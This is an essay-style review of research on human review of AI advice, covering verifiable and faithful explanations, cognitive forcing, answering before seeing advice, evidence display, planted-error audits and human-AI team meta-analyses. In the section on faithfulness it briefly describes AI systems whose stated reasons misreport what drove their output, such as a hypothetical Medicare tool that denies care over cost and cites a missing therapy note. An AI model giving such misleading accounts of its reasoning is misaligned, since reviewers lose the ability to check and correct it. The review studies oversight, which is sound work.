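### What makes a reason checkable

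Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the AI's answer is right. They compare this to mathematical problems such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take a very long search, but checking one only requires going through each connection.

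Highlighting part of a text can let a reader verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. Suppose an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. If the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, and in Fok and Weld's example the critic ends by calling the film terrible. For some decisions, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation could allow verification, because the outcome depends partly on things that have not happened yet.

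Checking an explanation may also show that the AI's reason is false but not that its decision is right. In the Medicare example, the clinician can open the file to check the claim that there is no record of physical therapy. If she finds the notes, the reason is false. If she finds none, the reason is true, but the denial could still be wrong, perhaps because therapy would have been pointless for this patient.

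Even a poor AI can be useful when people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone can accept the AI's right answers and do the other cases herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%. Without verification, it makes sense to follow whoever is more likely to be right. Fok and Weld argue that it is reasonable for a person who is right 60% of the time to follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even though researchers would count her as overrelying when the AI errs.

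Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In all five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, the human and AI as a team outperformed either alone. The team did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three it did just as well when the human saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. This is an impressive match, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public. They count written reasons for quiz answers as verifiable but not written reasons for LSAT answers, and someone who didn't know the results might have sorted them differently.

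A later experiment on LSAT questions came out differently. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compares four kinds of help:

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
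| Prediction with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations raised accuracy both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Greater compliance alone would have lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. The figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people who read its explanations scored more than 12 points higher than the AI. This is probably the best evidence that written reasons can help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. LSAT questions are an unusually favourable case, though, because readers can check the argument against the passage without outside knowledge. The 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found the opposite pattern on such questions, but in that study people had written the arguments for wrong answers to match the style of the good ones. A model's argument for a wrong answer may have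 gaps that a careful human writer would hide.

### Evidence about the case, or about the AI

In other recent work, explanations have raised people's accuracy without helping them catch the AI's errors. For *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced. GPT-5.1 judged each price from the car's photographs, from its specifications, and from the two combined. Everyone saw the combined verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some people also saw the two separate verdicts, some also saw written explanations, and some saw all of these.

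Explanations raised the share of correct final decisions from 61.8% to 63.9% among people who saw only the AI's overall verdict, and from 63.1% to 66.9% among those who also saw its partial verdicts. Every group would have done better by always following the AI. The gain came mainly from people accepting more of the correct advice (74.6% with explanations, 69.9% without). They overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues therefore warn that the gain is not evidence that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

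The researchers suggest that the explanations failed Fok and Weld's test because they described how the system had reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car. The partial verdicts could even mislead people. When the two partial verdicts agreed, showing them reduced the share of errors people caught from 37.5% to 25.0%, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right.

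Explanations that point to evidence in the case may work better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. On each bonus question, the humans agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. The humans' accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%, above the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AI answers.

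However, the explanations probably contributed little to the players' success. An observer who studied recordings of the games attributed 54.8% of revised answers to agreement between the AIs and only 4.4% to what the AIs had written. The explanations were also not randomly assigned, so the systems that cited clues may simply have been better. Gor and colleagues therefore do not claim that the citations caused players to switch answers.

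*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports a less encouraging result about citations. Its 46 physicians rated whether each source cited with the AI's answer supported it. When they thought at least one did, physicians who had started out wrong adopted right advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. But those who had started out right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when they thought a source supported it, compared with 92% otherwise. Some may have rated a source as supportive because they already believed the answer, so the citations may not have caused all of this. Still, the physicians had looked at the sources, and they usually gave up a right answer when they thought a source supported the wrong one.

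### Why radiologists and medical students seem to differ

The most prominent recent result in favour of explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each (2,020 assessments). Every case had a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. Some worked alone. Others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

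Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, 7.2 points more than those who saw the bare diagnosis, and 9.7 points more than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, medical students did worse on wrong advice when it came with a rationale, so the studies appear to conflict.

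The two studies agree on average accuracy, which rationales raised for the students too. They appear to conflict over wrong advice, where the radiologists' results are less favourable than the conclusion suggests. The radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. When a wrong diagnosis came with only a few words around it, they followed it 25.0% of the time if those words were accurate and 30.6% if they weren't. Step-by-step reasoning was much safer than the list, whose first entry they followed at least 63% of the time when it was wrong, but it offered no visible protection compared with the bare diagnosis.

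Some of the 7.2 points must have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it gave only the diagnosis. By the accuracy formula, that difference alone would add between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on how often the radiologists found the right diagnosis when GPT-4 had missed it. Radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But the reasoning had no significant effect when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. They note that this also removes cases where the AI's help made a larger difference. The groups were also small (23 radiologists saw the reasoning and 24 saw only the diagnosis), and the 95% interval for the 7.2 points runs from 0.3 to 14.2.

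Expertise probably explains part of what remains. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), misleading explanations made 111 novice medical students less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly help them. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments on skin conditions that later appeared in *Nature Medicine*, with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right. But lay people were also much easier to mislead than physicians.

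According to Xu in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the difference arises because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion in the first place. However, explanations written by a language model improved clinicians' accuracy less than any other kind in the study, so the people best able to catch a bad explanation may gain little even when the explanation is sound.

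The tasks differ as well. A radiologist can look at the scan to see whether the feature GPT-4 describes is there. The students had only the text of an exam question, and the rationale largely repeated it. One question asked which drug to give a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and raised blood fats. GPT-4o recommended atorvastatin, a statin, over fenofibrate, and went through his test results one by one. A student could check every number against the question. But the recommendation depended on the claim that statins are the first choice for such a patient, and a student who already knew whether that was true would have had little need for the rationale.

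The format of an explanation may matter less than it seems. Whenever GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, its reasoning also contained an error for the radiologists to find. But they don't seem to have judged the diagnosis by the reasoning. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if it was not.

### Knowing enough to check

The student would need to know the answer already to check the rationale. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) raise this objection more generally in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and pick each person's profession from five options. An AI gave its prediction, and for about half the participants it also highlighted the words that had most influenced that prediction. The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the AI got wrong.

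They measured how difficult each biography was by how much people disagreed about it without the AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is:

1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8

The score is 0 if everyone chooses the same profession and 1 if they spread evenly over the five. The 14 biographies ranged from 0.10, where 92% chose the same answer, to 0.66, where about 47% did. On the easiest biographies, people who saw highlights agreed with the AI's mistakes less often than people who saw none. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder and may have reversed for the hardest. The change was statistically significant for agreement with the AI but not for accuracy, and 14 biographies is a small sample. Even on the easy ones, people were less accurate when they saw the AI's mistake than when they had no AI.

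The maze experiment had the opposite result, with explanations helping only when the task was hard. The two tasks were hard in different ways. A large maze takes more effort, but it has a definite answer and anyone can recognise a wall. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but the person could plausibly be a teacher or a professor, and a reader who can't decide between them has nothing to check the highlights against. Zhang and colleagues think many real decisions are hard in this second way, including diagnoses from medical images that are equally complex but differ in how clear the diagnosis is.

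The title claims too much if taken literally. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw only the AI's prediction got fewer than half the questions right, yet others could use the explanations to correct many of its errors. They needed to recognise a sound argument, which is easier than producing one. Fok and Weld likewise require only that a person know enough to tell a good solution from a bad one. But the objection does narrow the kind of work where explanations are promising. Zhang and colleagues suggest supervising large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. A Medicare reviewer could use an explanation to find a missing therapy note, but on the harder question of whether an operation is necessary, she might be unsure and have only the software's opinion to go on.

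### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what led the AI to its output. Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters less than verifiability when someone has a single decision to make. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out the justification afterwards, and that justification can still let others check the answer. Similarly, a route through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit by some other method.

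When a reviewer uses an explanation to judge the AI itself, the explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it shows what the system really used. If a system for detecting lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust it, but only if the highlighting is faithful. Or suppose the Medicare software recommended a denial because the procedure was expensive, and then produced the sentence about physical therapy. The clinician looks for therapy notes, finds none and signs the denial. She has verified the stated reason without learning why the software recommended the denial. If the patient later supplies the notes, the software may recommend another denial with a different reason.

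A model's written reasoning can leave out what mattered to its answer, even though it may look like a record of how the model got there. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that explanations can be unfaithful and therefore of little help in verifying how a model reasoned. Highlighted words can be unfaithful too, because many of the methods that produce them only approximate how the model works, as Fok and Weld point out. Zhang and colleagues used one of these methods for the biographies.

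A reviewer usually can't tell that an explanation is unfaithful by reading it more carefully. She can still check a stated fact against the file, even if that fact didn't influence the model, but she can't rule out an influence that the explanation doesn't mention.

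## Whether the review procedure can protect independent judgement

Critics and defenders of AI explanations agree that a reviewer with her own opinion of a case can make good use of an explanation. They disagree about whether we can count on her to have her own opinion. Critics think most people start from the AI's answer and reasons once they have seen them. Defenders think a better procedure can prevent this. The software could hide its answer until the reviewer has given hers, show her the documents and leave the conclusion to her, or present arguments for several answers at once.

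Any such procedure improves discernment only if it reduces people's acceptance of wrong advice by more than their acceptance of right advice.

### Answering before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, automatic response so that people have to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with AI advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or choose an answer first and then decide whether to change it. The three steps gave similar results, so the table combines them.

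| Finding the ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people avoid the AI's errors but did not make them more accurate overall. By the accuracy formula, the share who were right when the AI was right must have fallen from about 72% to about 67%. People therefore accepted wrong advice 16 percentage points less often and right advice about five points less often, which suggests they got better at telling the two apart as well as agreeing less. They still did much worse than people without AI on the cases the AI got wrong, and worse overall than the AI alone.

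Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys mental effort. They conclude that forcing mostly benefited those who scored high. That is true of the complete task, which included picking the best replacement. But when the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient by similar amounts, raising the share who did so from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers.

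High scorers trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while low scorers rated them about the same. Participants overall did best on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses software by user ratings could therefore pick the wrong one. A researcher suggests in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* that professionals may be more tolerant of extra steps when the stakes are high, but people tend to abandon demanding systems in routine work.

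Later tests of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients (n = 373) in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several forcing designs in AI-assisted writing and found that none significantly reduced overreliance compared with no forcing.

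*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong et al., 2025) tested showing people only part of an explanation so that they would have to work out the rest. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting mistakes in a text. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but complete explanations reduced it more. Perhaps people could easily check a complete solution in these tasks, and hiding part of it only made checking harder.

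### Whether the first answer survives

Asking for an answer first ensures that the reviewer forms an opinion before she sees the AI's advice, but she may still abandon it afterwards. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements, in which people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong assessment judged more accurately than people who had. This shows that wrong advice makes judgements less accurate, but to show that answering first prevents this, the researchers would need to compare the final judgements of both groups.

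*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathologists' first and final assessments. On average, the pathologists moved about halfway towards the AI's answer, whether it was better or worse than their own. They seemed to move further under time pressure.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. Seventy US doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a collaborator. In the AI-first group, doctors saw its analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, they wrote down their answers, pasted them into the system with the case, and then saw its analysis. The system could also show both groups where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

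The AI-second doctors scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. The AI-first doctors scored 85%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The overall difference between the two groups could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient. They were also slightly faster, at 631 seconds per case against 688. When the researchers left out six AI-second doctors who had not followed the instructions, this gap grew from 57 to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

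These results do not show that answering after the AI harms discernment. The AI scored higher than the unaided doctors, so the AI-first group may have copied it more. The AI's second opinion was less independent than it looked. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% when it hadn't. The model was sometimes influenced even when Everett and colleagues told it to disregard the doctor's answers. A procedure that asks the reviewer to answer first should therefore hide her answer from the AI.

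### The heart-sounds study

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports what happens when the AI gets worse during the work. The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They first read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its recommendations to be right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In this last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a graph from a different recording, as a further clue that the system was broken.

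Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that this second group would be better at overriding wrong advice.

Across both groups, final accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. The recordings had not become harder, because in the group that gave a first answer before the final one, first answers stayed about as accurate throughout. From the second block onwards, participants who had the AI's help did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% reported it when asked directly about changes.

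In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so a participant's accuracy equals the share of recommendations they overrode. Anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation first overrode 64.6% of the advice, while those who answered first overrode 52.1%. But each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −2 to 27 percentage points, so it is safer to conclude that answering first didn't help than that it did harm.

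The study has other limits. Real systems rarely fail so completely or so fast, and doctors usually know more about the patient. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last one combined bad advice with mismatched graphs, so their effects can't be separated. Still, the participants' experience made no difference to the results.

Participants who answered first became less confident in their initial answers, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the 96% figure led them to question themselves instead of the AI. If the figure had still been true, this would have been reasonable. Suppose a physician is right about 75% of recordings on her own, the AI is right about 96%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the AI is:

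(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) ≈ 0.89

When the AI is accurate enough, a reviewer who disagrees with it should usually give up her own answer, however carefully she reached it. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 60%, the chance that it is right when they disagree is only 0.33, and she should usually keep her answer. By answering before she sees the AI's answer, she can find out that they disagree, but she still won't know how accurate the AI is now.

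Her employer could find out from the recorded answers. Under the same assumptions, a physician would disagree with the AI in about 30% of cases if the AI was right 90% of the time, and in 75% if it was always wrong. A hospital that kept these records would notice the rise in disagreement within days, even if none of its doctors did. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions than a physician under time pressure. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a similar proposal for radiologists to record their impression before seeing the AI's, so that trainees can study the disagreements.

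### Showing the evidence

Another approach is to put the underlying documents next to the AI's answer so that the reviewer can easily read them herself. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowd workers assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw a language model's verdict of true or false and its stated certainty. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, a second saw reasons for the model's level of certainty, and a third saw neither. Everyone could open the two documents the model had used, and they had to decide whether to use its verdict or do more research.

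| | Reasons for verdict | Reasons for certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

People used the AI's correct verdicts about twice as often as its wrong ones, and the explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. This may well be true, but every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped. Choosing to do more research also takes less conviction than overriding the AI.

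The table does suggest a drawback to adding explanations. People who had one to read were less likely to open all the documents. They may have saved effort without losing accuracy, but that depends on the explanation being a fair summary. The researchers warn that an explanation that quoted evidence out of context could be very persuasive.

The researchers also tried out the task on a few people beforehand. When asked whether a claim was true, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people use AI advice, so they changed the question and added a limit of five minutes per claim. For an employer who wants independent judgement, having people read the documents and ignore the AI may be the better result, although it saves less time. In the Medicare example, this would mean showing the clinician the patient's file and asking her whether the treatment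 is necessary, rather than whether she accepts the denial.

### Arguing for more than one answer

Software can also present competing hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, without recommending any (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026, *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*). Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, calls this evaluative AI.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 450 people in Germany, who reported illegal posts in a mock social media feed and had to pick the law that each post broke. One group saw a single highlighted law with a short rationale, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no AI help. Everyone with AI help received good advice on one illegal post and bad advice on another.

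When the advice was bad, 74.0% of people who saw arguments on both sides picked the right law, compared with 46.0% of those who saw a single recommendation. When the advice was good, 82.0% of those who saw both sides picked the right law, compared with 86.7%. The second difference could be due to chance, but the researchers could not rule out a real loss. Gaining 28 points on bad advice while losing about five on good advice is a clear improvement in discernment. If both differences are real, though, showing both sides would lower average accuracy wherever the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. With good advice, the median decision also took longer with arguments on both sides, at 236 seconds compared with 204 for a recommendation.

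The arguments may not explain the result, because the researchers added them at the same time as they removed the recommendation. People might have done just as well with neither. For many of the laws, the arguments were thin or just placeholders. People who saw them also wrote no better justifications for their reports, so there is little sign that they thought more deeply. In Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations and Khanna and colleagues' two-drug format, people could still see which answer the AI preferred, and neither format clearly helped. Hiding the AI's preference may therefore matter more than presenting the other side's case. An experiment cited in *AI Watchdog* also suggests this, because people showed better discernment when the AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation.

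### Warning about doubtful cases

Software could also show rationales only when the AI is probably right, but this requires a source of information other than the AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that used other models as the source. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, this group was shown a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models.

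Physicians with these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Unlike a rationale, a second set of models can supply new information about whether a particular answer is right, which the physician in the heart-sounds calculation lacked. But the gain is an average over good and bad recommendations, so it doesn't show whether physicians also rejected more good ones. The models could also make the same mistake, and then the light would be green for a wrong answer.

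### Planting errors

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and in several the AI was wrong in a quarter to a half of cases. A reviewer at work might spend months checking an AI that is wrong in one case in twenty, or one in a hundred. In *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), the governance adviser Mark Neely proposes that any organisation relying on human review should slip known errors into the reviewers' work, measure how many they catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer.

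Researchers already use planted errors in the laboratory. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues did so in the mammogram experiment that EDPS cites. The AI's suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust in the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The review cautions against applying these results to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

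A workplace test also needs cases in which the reviewer doesn't see the AI's answer, because reviewers can make the same mistake as the AI without relying on it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 56.9% of the consultations where it had shown them one. When the AI's wrong suggestion was hidden, doctors' errors still matched it 40.4% of the time. Seeing the suggestion may have caused the difference of about 16 points, which was not statistically significant, but it can't explain the matching errors that doctors would have made anyway.

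The results must also include cases where the advice is right, as Mishra and colleagues' results do, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. For the Medicare clinician, a planted error might be a recommendation to deny treatment for lack of therapy notes when the notes are in the file. Requests that she should deny would go into the same queue. Someone would have to intercept the test cases before they affected a patient.

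Such a test is feasible in a large organisation. Distinguishing a catch rate of 40% from one of 60%, with the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 97 planted errors under each procedure. If one case in a hundred is a planted error, each procedure needs 9,700 reviews, or about five weeks' work for ten people who each handle 40 cases a day. The test would need more reviews if reviewers differ greatly in skill, and the organisation would have to repeat it over several months to see whether any benefit lasts.

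Reviewers who know about the test may become more careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people paid for accuracy were more likely to override AI advice and answered more accurately. A brief trial could therefore make ordinary review look better than it is. If the organisation kept planting errors permanently, the extra care would be part of the procedure and would count in its favour.

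An organisation could randomly assign reviewers to answer before seeing the AI's advice, to see arguments on both sides, or to carry on as before. If, after six months, reviewers using one of the new procedures still caught clearly more planted errors and accepted correct advice about as often as before, that would be strong evidence for the defenders. If they overrode correct and incorrect advice more often by the same amount, the procedure would only have made them harder to persuade.

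## The view that the human is there to catch errors

Most of the experiments so far scored reviewers on how many of the AI's mistakes they caught. If the reviewer is there to catch mistakes, the AI and the reviewer together should make fewer mistakes, or at least fewer serious ones, than the AI alone.

### How a less accurate person can help

A person who is less accurate than an AI can still improve its decisions if the two get different cases wrong. Suppose the AI gets 90% of yes-or-no decisions right, and the reviewer, working alone, gets 80% right. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 2% of cases (0.10 × 0.20). Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 98% of the time.

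The more their errors overlap, the less the reviewer can add. If e is the AI's error rate, h is the reviewer's and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of cases that both get wrong is:

e·h + ρ·√(e(1 − e)·h(1 − h))

In this example, a correlation of 0.25 raises that share from 2% to 5%. At a correlation of about 0.67 the share reaches 10%, so the reviewer is wrong in every case the AI gets wrong and catches none of its errors. Errors also overlap in practice. In the simulated consultations described earlier, doctors who weren't shown the AI's wrong diagnosis still made the same one about 40% of the time.

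Making different errors from the AI also does not guarantee that the reviewer will improve on it. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 26% of cases, and she is right in only 8 of every 26 disagreements. To do better than the AI alone, she has to be more than 2.25 times as likely to keep her answer in a disagreement when she is right as when she is wrong.

There are good reasons to expect an AI to make different errors from a person. It can fail at tasks people find trivial, such as counting the letter r in "strawberry", an example from *Human Learning about AI* (2024). Anyone who checked would notice that error. But the paper also studies the hypothesis that people expect an AI to struggle with the same tasks they do. If that is right, a reviewer may double-check the hard cases and approve, without checking, an easy one that the AI got wrong.

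The reviewer may also know something that isn't in the data. Suppose a Medicare patient had her physical therapy at a clinic that never sent in its notes. A clinician who learns this from a phone call has evidence the software never received, so she doesn't have to be better than the software at weighing evidence. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases, although a case study can't show how many bad decisions that judgement prevented.

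The software's average accuracy is also a poor guide to how it will do in situations unlike any in its training data, and someone has to deal with those. An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions people who took over from self-driving cars that were getting into danger. A driver can see the road for herself, so she is better placed than most people who review software's output.

### What the meta-analyses found

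*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium.

| Humans with AI, compared with | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
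|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where humans were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

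On average, people did better with the AI than on their own, but not as well as the better of the two working alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the arrangement most laws are written for. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to them.

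People and AI together did better than either alone where people were better than the AI. One study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. If errors were independent in both tasks, someone who always knew whom to believe would have scored about 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews. So people may have had plenty of room to improve on the AI in both tasks, but only those who were good at the task themselves could tell when to trust it. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis.

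This is awkward for the error-catching view, because organisations mostly buy AI for tasks it does better than their staff. However, the experiments mainly measured average performance. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions a few rare errors may be extremely harmful, and a human who prevents those could be worth having even if she lowers average accuracy. The argument is sound, but somebody still has to show that reviewers catch the most harmful errors in particular.

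The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature, chose the studies and extracted the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers, so it doesn't show that the problem has got worse since 2024. The agents may also have made mistakes. An auditing model from another company agreed with 83% of their decisions about which papers to include.

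People gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but the researchers report no such link for the comparison with the better of the human and the AI. We would expect this pattern if explanations made people agree more with an AI that was better than they were, but it could also arise because studies with explanations differ in other ways. Dividing the task between the human and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, though a human who does part of the task is no longer mainly a reviewer.

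There is surprisingly little evidence from medicine. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models, and could combine only two to estimate the effect on diagnostic accuracy. They estimate that the models raised accuracy by 59%, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of more than 90% to a thirtyfold rise. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always outperform it.

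### Overseeing biased advice

Lawmakers often want the reviewer to catch discrimination as well as plain mistakes. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" models used neither characteristic.

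The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants and earned more if the people they picked did well. Some had no AI. The rest saw an overall grade for each applicant and a breakdown of how much each characteristic had counted, including gender where the model used it. The researchers also warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

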